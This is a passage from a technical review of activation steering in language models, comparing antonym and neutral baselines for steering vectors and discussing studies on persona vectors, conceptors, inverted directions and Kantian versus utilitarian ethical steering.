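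The offset could explain this. Write the user's activation as $x + o$ and the activation for "Love" as $l + o$, where $o$ is the offset. Adding five times the second to the first gives

$$x + 5l + 6o .$$

The sum contains six times the usual offset. A transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before each layer processes it, so the user's content $x$ may shrink to as little as a sixth of its former share. Subtracting another prompt's activation first keeps the offset at its usual size. A blank space would do this about as well as "Hate", provided its activation contains the same offset.

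However, a reader of the post found no such advantage in a blind comparison of completions from 5 × Love and 5 × (Love − Hate). The reader judged 5 × Love more loving 15 times and 5 × (Love − Hate) more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. In several other trials they saw no difference. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

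The reader also suspected that subtracting might help because the residual stream contains a constant offset that nobody would want to add. They later withdrew this explanation, guessing that TransformerLens, the software library used for the experiments, already removed the offset because it centres everything that the layers write into the stream. But this centring only subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, which later layers ignore anyway. The offset is an average over texts, which the library does not remove, so it remains a reasonable explanation for any benefit of subtracting.

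When the reader asked for evidence, one author replied that it had probably not come from Love and Hate. Pairs had worked better in early testing, but the author had no experiment to cite.

The original case for subtracting an opposite was therefore based on an impression from early experiments. The offset may have done little harm in the reader's trial because "Love" takes up only a position or two, and the model could still process the rest of the prompt normally. I expect the offset to do more harm in methods that add a vector at every token.

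### Pairs that are not clean opposites

Turner and colleagues describe the second prompt as the opposite of the first and give "hate or indifference" as opposites of love. Indifference is close to neutral, so subtracting it keeps the intensity of love, while subtracting hate, which is also intense, cancels most of that intensity.

Several of the pairs in the forum post are not clean opposites either. Anger minus Calm, for example, combines two differences, because anger is unpleasant and agitated while calm is pleasant and relaxed. Suppose we score each emotion on pleasantness and arousal, using invented numbers, and place anger at (−1, 2) and calm at (1, −2). The direction is then (−2, 4), which is mostly arousal. A text about delighted excitement, at (1, 2), would score 60% as high on this "anger" direction as an angry text does. Subtracting delighted excitement instead of calm would cancel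 the arousal and leave only unpleasantness, but few people would call delighted excitement the opposite of anger.

Another pair is a negation. It subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". Both sentences are about weddings, so one might expect the topic to cancel. If every word is one token, the position-by-position subtraction pairs them like this:

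| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly | (padding) | (padding) |
| Subtracted | I | do | not | talk | about | weddings | constantly |

The words "do not" shift everything after them two places to the right, so "weddings" falls at different positions in the two prompts. The fourth vector contains weddings minus talk, and the sixth contains padding minus weddings. Only the first position cancels exactly. With this vector, a story that began with someone walking up to a friend turned into a conversation about an episode of "Wedding Season". The misalignment may partly explain why the vector worked. If the words had lined up, the subtraction would have removed much of the topic and left mainly the difference between doing something and not doing it.

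A third pair contrasts converting someone to Christianity with hurting them. The second prompt works more like a matched control than an antonym, because both prompts share the idea of intending to do something to a person. The subtraction should largely cancel that shared idea, leaving Christianity minus harm. Steering with this direction pushes the model towards religion and away from violence, and we can't tell from a religious completion whether the push away from violence contributed anything.

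### Persona vectors

With larger datasets, researchers don't have to depend on how two phrases happen to line up. In July 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use this method for 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They give the model one instruction in favour of the trait and one against it, and collect its answers to a set of questions under each. They then average the activations over all the tokens in each answer. The vector is the mean for the answers that express the trait minus the mean for those that don't.

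Because the activations come from the answers, the vector depends more on how the model behaves under each instruction than on the instruction's wording. But an answer that doesn't express a trait can be neutral or express the opposite, as when an answer that isn't pessimistic is either just factual or cheerful. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, follow the same approach and say their negative prompts are designed to elicit "opposite or neutral behavior". The recipe can therefore give an antonym baseline for one trait and something close to a neutral baseline for another. For hallucination, where a model makes up facts, the opposite is accuracy, which is also how a good assistant answers by default.

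This default affects how much a vector can change trait expression. Zeng, Emami and Choi tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, used gpt-oss-20b to score trait expression in both models from 0 to 100, and sorted the traits into three groups. Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. Steerable traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Intractable traits started below 70 and barely changed, or the recipe produced no usable vector for them.

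All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models. Steering raised these scores by an average of 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. For general traits such as sarcasm and hyperbole, the averages were 21.4 and 11.3. Part of this gap is a ceiling effect, because the models already sit near one pole of the task-related traits, and a score that starts at 90 can't rise by 20 points. Zeng, Emami and Choi steered only towards each trait, so their results don't show whether the reversed vectors would have made the models less resourceful.

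The recipe also needs a model that will write examples of both the concept and its opposite. When the word "evil" appeared in the instruction, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples, so there was nothing to average. Zeng, Emami and Choi avoided this by extracting the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and adding it to the original. Activation addition doesn't have this problem because it uses the activations of the prompts, not of text the model writes.

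### Reversing the direction

If a vector points from hate to love, subtracting it should move a model from love to hate. Many researchers rely on this. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues) uses positive and negative coefficients to control how strongly a behaviour appears. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds personality vectors from pairs of high-trait and low-trait examples and flips the sign to get the low end of each trait. Subtraction also worked well for Scherbakov and colleagues, whose honesty vector produced boasting when they subtracted it.

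Measured from neutral text, love is $s + d$ and hate is $s - d$, where $s$ is the component they share and $d$ is the component that separates them. The antonym direction is $2d$, so reversing it gives $-2d$, the same direction we would get by swapping love and hate. Adding $-2d$ to the average for loving texts gives the average for hateful ones. Adding $-d$ to a neutral text supplies the separating component of hate but not $s$, which hateful texts have and neutral ones lack, so the result may be colder without being as emotional as real hate.

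Reversing a vector with a neutral baseline is worse in this respect, because it gives $-s - d$, where the shared component has the wrong sign. Xu and Sun's optimistic and pessimistic directions, both measured from a plain instruction, had cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5 with each other. The reversed optimistic direction therefore has a similarity of −0.2 to −0.5 with the pessimistic one, which means it points partly away from pessimism. If the two directions have equal length, the reversed antonym direction is much closer to the pessimistic direction, with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.63, but the angle between them is still 50 to 60 degrees.

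Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested both signs of an antonym vector for sentiment on Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT model. They also tested a conceptor, a matrix that multiplies an activation instead of adding to it. A conceptor keeps the directions in which its training activations are large and shrinks the others. They trained theirs on positive and negative sentences together. Changing the sign of a training activation doesn't change the matrix, so a conceptor has no positive or negative end to reverse. It also needs no baseline, since nothing is subtracted.

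Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured success with a win ratio, the fraction of test prompts on which a classifier scores the steered output higher than the unsteered one. On a prompt from the negative pole, a win evidently means a more negative output, because they interpret a low ratio there as suppression of that pole.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
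| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor from both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present the first two rows as a weakness because neither vector strengthens sentiment in general. But the first vector usually did make the model more positive. Its ratio of 0.16 on negative prompts means that, apart from any ties, it made the output less negative on 84% of them. It also made the output more positive on 64% of the positive prompts. The reversed vector made 72% of the outputs on negative prompts more negative and up to 79% of those on positive prompts less positive. Each vector moved most outputs toward its own pole, as an antonym vector should, and worked on more prompts when they came from the opposite pole, where there was more room to move.

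The conceptor is instead meant to strengthen whichever sentiment the prompt already has. It did this on 76% of positive prompts and 48% of negative ones, the latter no better than chance. If these figures come from the smaller of the two test sets, which has 25 prompts per pole, the conceptor succeeded on three more positive prompts than the antonym vector.

An operator without a sign may also strengthen a bias the model already has. In a multiple-choice test of political opinions, the unmodified model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, and a political conceptor raised this to 84%. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues told the model beforehand that it was a Republican, the conceptor raised the share of left-leaning answers from 50% to 54% and of right-leaning answers from 44% to 46%, and the neutral answers disappeared. The conceptor made the model more political without steering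 it towards a particular side, for which an antonym direction would be the more natural tool.

This paper's terms can mislead. It calls the antonym difference "unipolar" because adding it favours one pole, although the vector comes from both. Its "bipolar" vector is the shared component $s$. The main comparison uses the bipolar vector but calls it DiffMean, a common name for the difference of means. On 500 held-out sentiment prompts, the conceptor won 68% of the time and this DiffMean 56%. A reader who takes DiffMean to be positive minus negative will wrongly conclude that the conceptor beat the antonym vector in that test.

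The paper also has geometric evidence that one pole can't replace a contrast. For sentiment in the two Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled activations contain at least 95% of the antonym difference, measured by squared length. The ten main directions of the positive sentences alone contain only about 10%, as do those of the negative sentences alone. The differences among positive sentences are therefore a poor guide to how they differ from negative ones.

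### Poles at different depths

An antonym vector treats two concepts as opposite ends of one line at a single layer. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) found signs that models process good and bad news at different depths. The study used sets of three prompts about the same event, such as an acceptance to a PhD programme, a rejection from it, and an email about it. At each layer, Venkatesh copied the activations from the good or bad version into a run on the neutral version and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. In three small Llama and Qwen models, the effect of good news peaked between 53% and 66% of the way through the model, and the effect of bad news peaked between 14% and 27%.

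This may be because words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive, as Venkatesh notes, so a model could detect bad news from single words, while good news may need more context. Whatever the cause, a researcher who computes good minus bad at a single layer may be using a layer where one concept has a strong influence and the other a weak one.

Venkatesh also built separate vectors for good and bad news, each against the neutral prompts and at its own layer, and added them to 50 unrelated neutral prompts. Adding the good-news vector moved 92% to 100% of the prompts towards positive words, and subtracting it moved 70% to 84% towards negative words. The bad-news vector did much worse. Its effect was strongly inverted in Llama and weak in the Qwen models. Going by these figures, subtracting the good-news vector was a better way to make a model more negative than adding the bad-news vector.

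I'm not sure the reversed vector made the models negative, though. The measure compares the probabilities of two lists of words, and the "negative" list is "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" is clearly a response to bad news, so a model that had become less enthusiastic would score as more negative. Reversing a vector with a neutral baseline should have this effect, since $-s - d$ removes emotion as well as cheerfulness. Venkatesh tried two other lists, with words such as "unfortunately" and "failed", and good and bad news still scored on opposite sides of neutral. But this check covered the model's responses to the original prompts, not the steering results.

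### Directions that steer backwards

A direction that separates two poles well can still steer the model the wrong way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such cases in attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean outputs on positive and negative examples. They measured how well this vector separated the two sets by the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In some heads this probability was high, yet adding the vector made the model express the concept less, and subtracting it made the model express it more. They found such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts, including corrigibility and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards).

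In earlier work on steering whole layers, the vector usually had the intended effect but had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, dataset and layer. By contrast, the vectors that Torop and colleagues describe have the opposite effect on average across all inputs, so flipping their sign makes them useful.

Torop and colleagues also found a way to detect inverted vectors without generating text. After adding a vector to one head, they look at later heads that also separate the concept well and measure whether those heads' outputs move towards the positive or the negative examples. They divide the movement by the normal spread of each head's scores to make heads comparable. A normal vector moves the outputs towards the positive examples, while an inverted one moves them towards the negative examples. They used this test to correct the signs in Inference-Time Intervention,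 an established method that steers the heads with the best separation. The correction improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

They treat the later heads' response as a symptom and don't claim it explains the inversion. Their experiments also concern single heads, so they don't show how often the inversion occurs for directions in the residual stream, where most of the vectors in this section come from.

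*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves, within its own model of how concepts combine, that no function of the steering vector and the difference vector can always predict the sign of the steering effect. Different combinations of underlying concepts can produce the same difference between two averages but respond to steering in opposite ways. In practice, one can find out which sign has the intended effect by generating a few texts with each and reading them.

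### Distance between the poles

Bas and Novak tested whether the vector between two opposite poles, such as cruelty and kindness, steers a model better when the model represents the poles very differently. They used 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, punctuation habits and imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour they wrote five positive and five negative prompts, combined each with 20 questions, and took the difference of means at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

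The separation between the poles did not predict the scores. The linear correlation was −0.045, and the rank correlation was −0.122. With 50 behaviours, the confidence interval for the linear correlation is about −0.32 to 0.24, so the study rules out a strong linear relationship but could have missed a weak one.

Bas and Novak describe separation in two ways, so it isn't entirely clear what they measured. The first is the average difference between the activations of positive and negative examples, which would be a distance inside the model. The second is the difference in trait expression between the two sets, which would compare the judge's scores for the texts. A model might represent two sets of answers very differently even if the judge scored them alike.

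A real effect could also have cancelled out. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression peaked at low or moderate strengths, then fell as the text broke down. If they did not scale the vectors to equal length, a larger separation would mean a stronger push at the same coefficient. That would raise trait expression at low coefficients and lower it at high ones, so an average over both might show no relationship.

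The kind of behaviour mattered much more than the distance. Steering scored 90.8 on average for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 that the same model reached when told to adopt the trait. For public figures it scored 51.4, against 89.1 with an instruction. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Public figures may also have scored lower because Marie Curie, unlike extraversion, has no opposite, so her negative examples can only be answers from someone else. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

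A concept can have a recognised opposite and still not give a direction that steers reliably. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists measure on scales from low to high, are useful for detecting traits, but their effect on steering depends strongly on context. In settings such as customer service, the model resisted both the vectors and plain instructions.

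Bas and Novak also found that as they added more examples, the distance between the poles shrank and steering improved. Noise in the two averages would produce this pattern, because it makes the measured difference longer on average and shrinks with more examples. If two poles look unusually far apart on a handful of examples, much of that distance may be noise, which contributes nothing to steering.

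## Neutral baselines: subtracting an empty prompt or a plain instruction

A neutral baseline lets researchers find a direction for a concept without choosing an opposite, which is useful because many concepts have no obvious one. For example, they can get a direction for pirate talk by subtracting ordinary talk. The direction contains everything that the pirate examples have and the ordinary ones lack, so it depends on which examples count as ordinary. Researchers have called several kinds of baseline "neutral", and each leaves something different in the direction: blank prompts, lists of unrelated words, plain instructions, a chatbot's usual answers, and stories in which nothing emotional happens.

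### Things called neutral

A blank token or an empty prompt contains the offset and very little else. Turner and colleagues subtracted one from "weddings" in GPT-2 XL. The result keeps everything that separates a real word from a blank, which includes weddings but also features that "volcanoes" would share, such as being a noun and having a topic.

Subtracting a single blank prompt also puts that prompt's peculiarities into every direction. Suppose that weddings and volcanoes contribute the vectors $a$ and $b$, that the blank prompt's peculiarities contribute $n$, and that all three vectors are orthogonal and have equal length. The two directions are then $a - n$ and $b - n$. Their dot product is $\lVert n \rVert^2$ and each has a squared length of $2\lVert n \rVert^2$, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though the cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$ is 0.

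Averaging over many neutral examples shrinks $n$. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, uses prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracts the average for 152 unrelated words. This also removes some of what words have in common from the direction.

A plain instruction matches the styled prompt more closely than an empty prompt does. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a plain prompt that told the model it was having a conversation about some topic, and a styled prompt that also asked for a quality such as conciseness. Subtracting the plain version cancels the topic, but the direction still reflects the request for a style, along with any side effects of that request.

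Those side effects can be large. Cho and colleagues had a model judge pairs of styled and neutral answers on twelve qualities, and compared their lengths. Answers meant to be detailed, outgoing or expert were typically longer than the neutral ones in more than 70% of comparisons. The model judged concise answers more expert than neutral ones only 26% of the time, so a conciseness direction measured against neutral answers probably includes some loss of apparent expertise.

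They also tried to restore expertise to Llama 3's concise answers by adding a vector for it. The share of answers that seemed more expert than the neutral ones rose from 28% to 66%, but the share that seemed more concise fell from 81% to 37%. When the prompt asked for both qualities instead, the shares were 71% for expertise and 48% for concision. Most of the conflict is therefore between the two qualities themselves, and the vector made it somewhat worse.

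An added instruction can affect a model's activations more than the question itself. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) compares activations at the last token of a prompt in Microsoft's Phi-3 model. Different questions with the same instruction to answer in Urdu had more similar activations than the same question with and without the instruction. Subtracting the plain question's activations from those of the question with the instruction should therefore capture the instruction quite well. But when the prompt left the instruction out, steering raised compliance only from about 10% to about 30%, while models given the written instruction complied 60% to 90% of the time.

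Some vectors may make a model more obedient in general. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), difference-of-means vectors made a model follow instructions from both the system prompt and the user more often. But random vectors did the same when scaled up, so obedience may just be a common result of disturbing the model.

A chat model's ordinary answers already show particular traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the default activations of three chat models with vectors for many roles and traits. Gemma's default was close to "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's to "educational" and "meticulous", and Llama's to "patient" and "diplomatic". If we subtract Gemma's ordinary answers from its calm ones, the resulting direction may contain little calm. If we subtract them from its pirate answers, the direction will contain both pirate talk and a shift away from the methodical assistant. Directions for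 other unusual roles would share that shift.

The most closely matched baseline is a text about the same situation without the concept. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version. In one scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he reads the fund's statement and finds that the balance has grown by 4%. The two versions share people and documents, and are 82 and 81 words long.

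Subtracting the twin cancels the family, the money and the length. Neither text contains a word like "furious", so the difference can't come from one. But the difference still includes the betrayal and the high stakes, which accompany the father's anger but aren't anger themselves. It might also include vividness, so Keeman adds 48 vivid scenes with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass. If these scenes score highly on a direction, it probably tracks vivid writing rather than emotion.

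Even a closely matched neutral text lacks emotion of any kind, so the directions for rage, grief and joy will all contain whatever emotional texts have in common. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) measures emotion directions in Llama-3.1-8B against neutral sentences and finds that the direction for pain has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. Joy is closer to pain than anger is, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the overlap. The overlap might have been larger without neutral-text cleanup, which removes the main axes of variation in neutral text from each direction.

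Some researchers call a baseline neutral when it isn't. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses the term for the average over six emotions. This is a concept-set mean, so subtracting it cancels much of what the emotions share.

### Testing a vector against its competitor

The shared component matters most when someone wants one concept but not related ones. Xu and Sun tested this with two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, an act is right only if everyone could follow the rule behind it. In act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the most welfare. A user who asks for utilitarian reasoning wants more than general talk about ethics.

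One study used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each of 64 moral situations, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32, under several instructions. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and a short explanation. Each of the others asked for the same thing under a named theory, which it also defined. The researchers subtracted the neutral activation from each theory's activation and averaged the differences over the situations to get one vector per theory. They also tried two other ways of deriving a vector from the same differences. They then added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered eight new situations.

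A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria: whether the answer used the theory's standard, whether it applied the standard to the situation, and whether that supported the conclusion. Naming a theory earned no points. Dividing the total by 6 gives a score from 0 to 1.

Researchers usually compare a vector with no steering or with a random vector. A "Kantian" vector that made a model more moralistic in general would pass both comparisons. Xu and Sun therefore compare it with the vector built in the same way for the competing theory, and call this the competing-target test. Write $Y_K(v_U)$ for the Kantian score of an answer produced with the utilitarian vector, and so on. The specificity of the pair is

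$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big] .$$

If both vectors increase moral talk and so raise the Kantian score by 0.2, the 0.2 cancels in the first bracket. If the Kantian vector increases moral talk more, the excess raises the first bracket and lowers the second, so most of it cancels in the average.

They set a margin of 1/12 in advance, or half a point on the six-point rubric, and classed a pair as below the margin only if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1/12. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is small. To check that the judge could tell the theories apart, they also ran the same comparison with written instructions in place of vectors.

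| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of written instructions with definitions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on specificity for any pair of vectors | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pairs of vectors giving identical answers at the higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Instructions that only named the theory gave similar results, between 0.74 and 0.98. Each instruction raised the score for its own theory and lowered the score for the other. The two vectors moved both scores alike, and every configuration was below the margin in every model.

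The identical answers are useful evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, since no scoring method can separate two vectors that produce the same answer word for word. In Qwen, though, most of these answers also matched the unsteered one, so the vectors had no effect in those cases.

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer followed the policy and scored 0.83 for both theories. With the Kantian instruction, it argued from universal rules and scored 1 and 0. With either vector, it gave nearly the same answer as it did unsteered and again scored 0.83 for both.

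The vectors in this test were rather weak. The strongest was between a sixth and a half of its natural length (the length of the average difference before any rescaling), and none improved its own theory's score enough to be useful. Two vectors that have little effect will look interchangeable whatever they contain, so Xu and Sun repeated the comparison at natural length and at twice that length. Only OLMo had pairs that reached the margin, with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14, about a seventh of the effect of prompting. Even in those pairs, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more.

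Eight situations is a small sample. Xu and Sun repeated the main configuration on 24 more, and the upper bounds over all 32 were between 0.01 and 0.04. The judge is a bigger concern, since no people scored the answers. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on the class of every configuration it checked, but the two judges' Kantian scores had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.34. The separation by written instructions is large enough to hold despite such disagreement, but small differences between vectors are much less certain.

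### The shared and specific components

The geometry of the vectors helps to explain this result. As with love and hate, $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where the shared component $s$ is half the sum of the two vectors and the specific component $d$ is half their difference.

Suppose both vectors have length $r$ and their cosine similarity is $c$. Then

$$\lVert v_K - v_U \rVert^2 = r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2c = 2r^2(1-c) .$$

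Since $d$ is half of $v_K - v_U$, its length is $r\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. As a fraction of the whole vector's length, this is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}} .$$

When the vectors have equal length, $s$ and $d$ are at right angles, so $\rho^2$ is the specific component's share of the squared length. If $\rho$ is 0.25, then $c$ is 0.875 and the share is about 6%. Xu and Sun measured cosine similarities of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so $\rho$ is between 0.22 and 0.28 and the share is between 5% and 8%. For comparison, the share would be 50% for two unrelated directions at right angles.

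If effects are proportional to the vectors, the fraction $\rho$ also predicts the result of the competing-target test. Because $s$ has the same effect under both vectors, it cancels out of the specificity, leaving $\rho$ times the effect of an equally long vector that points entirely along $d$. With $\rho$ near a quarter, a theory's vector would have to be about four times as long as one along $d$ to separate the theories equally well.

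Changing the source of the situations or the position of the instruction altered the vectors more than changing the theory did. Vectors for the same theory had average cosine similarities of only 0.65 to 0.82 when the situations came from different collections, and 0.70 to 0.84 when one vector was made with the instruction before the situation and the other with it after. All of these averages are lower than the similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors in the same model.

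### What the two theories share

The instructions for both theories are longer than the neutral one, mention ethics, and ask the model to apply a framework. Any of these could have produced the shared component, so Xu and Sun built directions from additional instructions to find out which did.

One instruction asked the model to apply an ethical framework without naming any. Another added an unrelated paragraph as long as the definitions. At every layer of all three models, $s$ was closer to the direction for the unnamed framework than to the direction for the extra paragraph. Adding the paragraph's direction during generation left both scores unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Vectors from instructions that named a theory without defining it had much the same effect as the original ones.

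The vectors for three other theories (virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism) contained most of the same component, so it isn't specific to Kant and utilitarianism. It isn't specific to ethics either, since the component shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the ethical one. Xu and Sun conclude that $s$ mostly represents a request to apply some framework. The neutral instruction contains no such request, so subtracting it leaves that component in every theory's vector.

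Adding $s$ alone moved answers towards Kant in every model, by a seventh to a third of the effect of prompting. A random vector of the same length also moved them towards Kant, by about a tenth, and the effect of $s$ was clearly larger only in OLMo. A user who adds the "utilitarian" vector may therefore get slightly more Kantian answers.

### Subtracting the competitor instead

The obvious remedy is an antonym baseline that treats each theory as the other's opposite. The subtraction cancels the shared request and leaves $2d$.

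At its natural length, the direct Kant-minus-utilitarian direction recovered only about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, no more than a random direction did. But the comparison favoured the random direction, which was as long as a theory's own vector. The formula for $\rho$ implies that the direct direction is only about half that long.

At higher strengths, the direct direction recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect before the answers deteriorated too much. A random direction of comparable length recovered at most an eighth, so the larger effect seems to come from the content of the direction. However, by the second judge's scores, the recovery from adding the direct direction was at or below zero, so even this partial success is in doubt.

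The baseline can't be the only problem, because this direction contains no shared request and still falls well short of prompting. Xu and Sun also replaced the activation at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the activation it has when the prompt includes the written instruction. The model then assigned the same probabilities to its next token as it did with the instruction, but its full answers showed at most a tenth of prompting's effect. A written instruction occupies many positions in the prompt, and the model can draw on all of them as it writes, so changing the activation at one position doesn't replace them, whatever the baseline.

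In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much better control over the same choice between theories. They look for directions along which activations vary a lot under one theory and little under the other, so that variation common to both doesn't dominate. They also block some connections inside the model that they associate with the unwanted theory.

But Yuan and colleagues measure success mainly by which theory the answer names. They count an answer as utilitarian if it mentions only utilitarianism, and they compare the probabilities of the two theories' names after the words "From a". A method could do well on these measures by changing the label without changing the reasons, and Xu and Sun give no credit for labels. However, Yuan and colleagues' human evaluation supports their method, so the two studies' results may differ partly because of the extra intervention and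 partly because of the measure.

### Concepts that share less

A neutral baseline can pass this test. Xu and Sun also applied the test to their optimistic and pessimistic tone vectors. Their cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5 give a $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.63, at least twice as high as for most of the ethical vectors. At twice their natural length, the tone vectors had specificities of 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin, and each moved answers towards its own tone. The effect was between a quarter and two fifths of what prompting for a tone achieved, compared with about a sixth at most for the ethical pairs.

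This fits the idea that the size of the shared component determines how well a neutral baseline works, but the evidence is only one success and one failure. Tone may also be easier to steer, because a few cheerful words can make any sentence more optimistic, while a Kantian argument has to stay coherent over several sentences.

Results from a speech model are more varied. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, towards four emotions. Each steering vector was the average activation for recordings in one emotion minus the average for neutral recordings. A separate model then estimated how likely each emotion was in Moshi's speech.

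Steering towards sadness worked, with an average probability of 0.65 for sad. Steering towards surprise mostly produced happy speech, with average probabilities of 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprise. Steering towards anger also produced more happiness than anger. A simple classifier could distinguish these three emotions from the activations about two thirds of the time, against one third by chance, so the activations contained information that separates them, but subtracting neutral from the averages mostly failed to isolate it.

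Kuli built the vectors separately from two groups of speakers. The two versions of the anger vector had a cosine similarity of 0.65, and anger had a similarity of 0.60 with surprise. Changing the emotion from anger to surprise therefore made only slightly more difference than changing the speakers. Similarly, in Xu and Sun's study, changing the theory made less difference than changing the collection of situations. The sadness vector, however, was far from all the others.

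Removing the shared direction completely lowered the probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.02, so the direction evidently contained something that angry speech needs, perhaps its high energy. Removing half of it raised the probability of anger to 0.29 and halved the unwanted happiness. Surprise got worse with any removal.

These results come from one compressed model, and nobody listened to the recordings. Moshi itself also caused some of the failure. When Kuli had it reproduce real angry recordings, the output kept only 40% of their anger score.

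Personality vectors show a similar limit. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all the trait vectors to be at right angles substantially weakened steering, so its method separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. A shared component can be part of the concept or a contaminant. Emotional energy, for example, is part of anger, and removing all of it leaves something that isn't quite anger. But a utilitarian argument can be specifically utilitarian without whatever it shares with a Kantian one.

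### Matching the neutral examples

Better matching can remove accidental differences such as topic and length, but not the shared request or the general presence of emotion, which a neutral text lacks by definition. It is still worth doing, though it can take a lot of work.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares mathematical problems, which require reasoning, with factual questions, which require memory. The problems were so much longer that length alone predicted very well which set a prompt came from. Pairing problems with questions of nearly the same length fixed this but left only 20 usable examples. Averages over fewer examples are noisier, so strict matching can replace a systematic error with a random one.

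Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, match activations instead of texts, so they don't have to discard any positive examples. For every token in the positive texts, they search a batch of tokens from the negative texts for the one with the most similar activation, and subtract that activation. An activation contains information about both the token and its context. If the nearest match is the same word in another context, the information about the word should cancel, leaving the difference in context.

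Several positive tokens can have the same nearest neighbour. If a fraction $w_j$ of them match the negative activation $h_j$, the average of all the differences is

$$\mu_C - \sum_j w_j h_j .$$

This is still a difference of means, but the baseline gives more weight to negatives that resemble the positives. That helps when they share wording or format, but the search compares whole activations, so it can also select negatives that contain some of the concept. For example, one of the study's datasets contrasts biomedical answers with general chatbot answers. The nearest match for a sentence about cancer may be a sentence about health, and subtracting it would remove some of the medical content along with the shared wording.

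Hiramatsu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences instead of using this average as their final vector. The autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few of 16 learned vectors. Language models then describe what each learned vector does and discard those that are irrelevant, unclear or redundant.

To test the remaining vectors, they steered answers to 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept steering had introduced into each answer. They then measured how similar these concepts were to each other. On the biomedical data, at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary difference of means scored 0.21 and the new vectors averaged 0.33. The new vectors' average was higher in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer.

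This improvement comes from the whole procedure. Hiramatsu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder's vectors with randomly chosen individual differences and kept the filtering. The differences that passed the filter beat the ordinary difference of means in five of the seven combinations where any passed, so filtering accounts for part of the gain. But those individual differences also came from nearest-neighbour pairs, so the comparison doesn't measure what the pairing contributed.

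The measure also favours narrow concepts. A vector for cell signalling will introduce more similar concepts than one for biomedicine as a whole, even if the broad vector is a good direction for biomedicine. Testing whether nearest-neighbour matching improves a concept direction would require computing the difference of means with matched and unmatched negatives, then steering with both resulting vectors at the same length.

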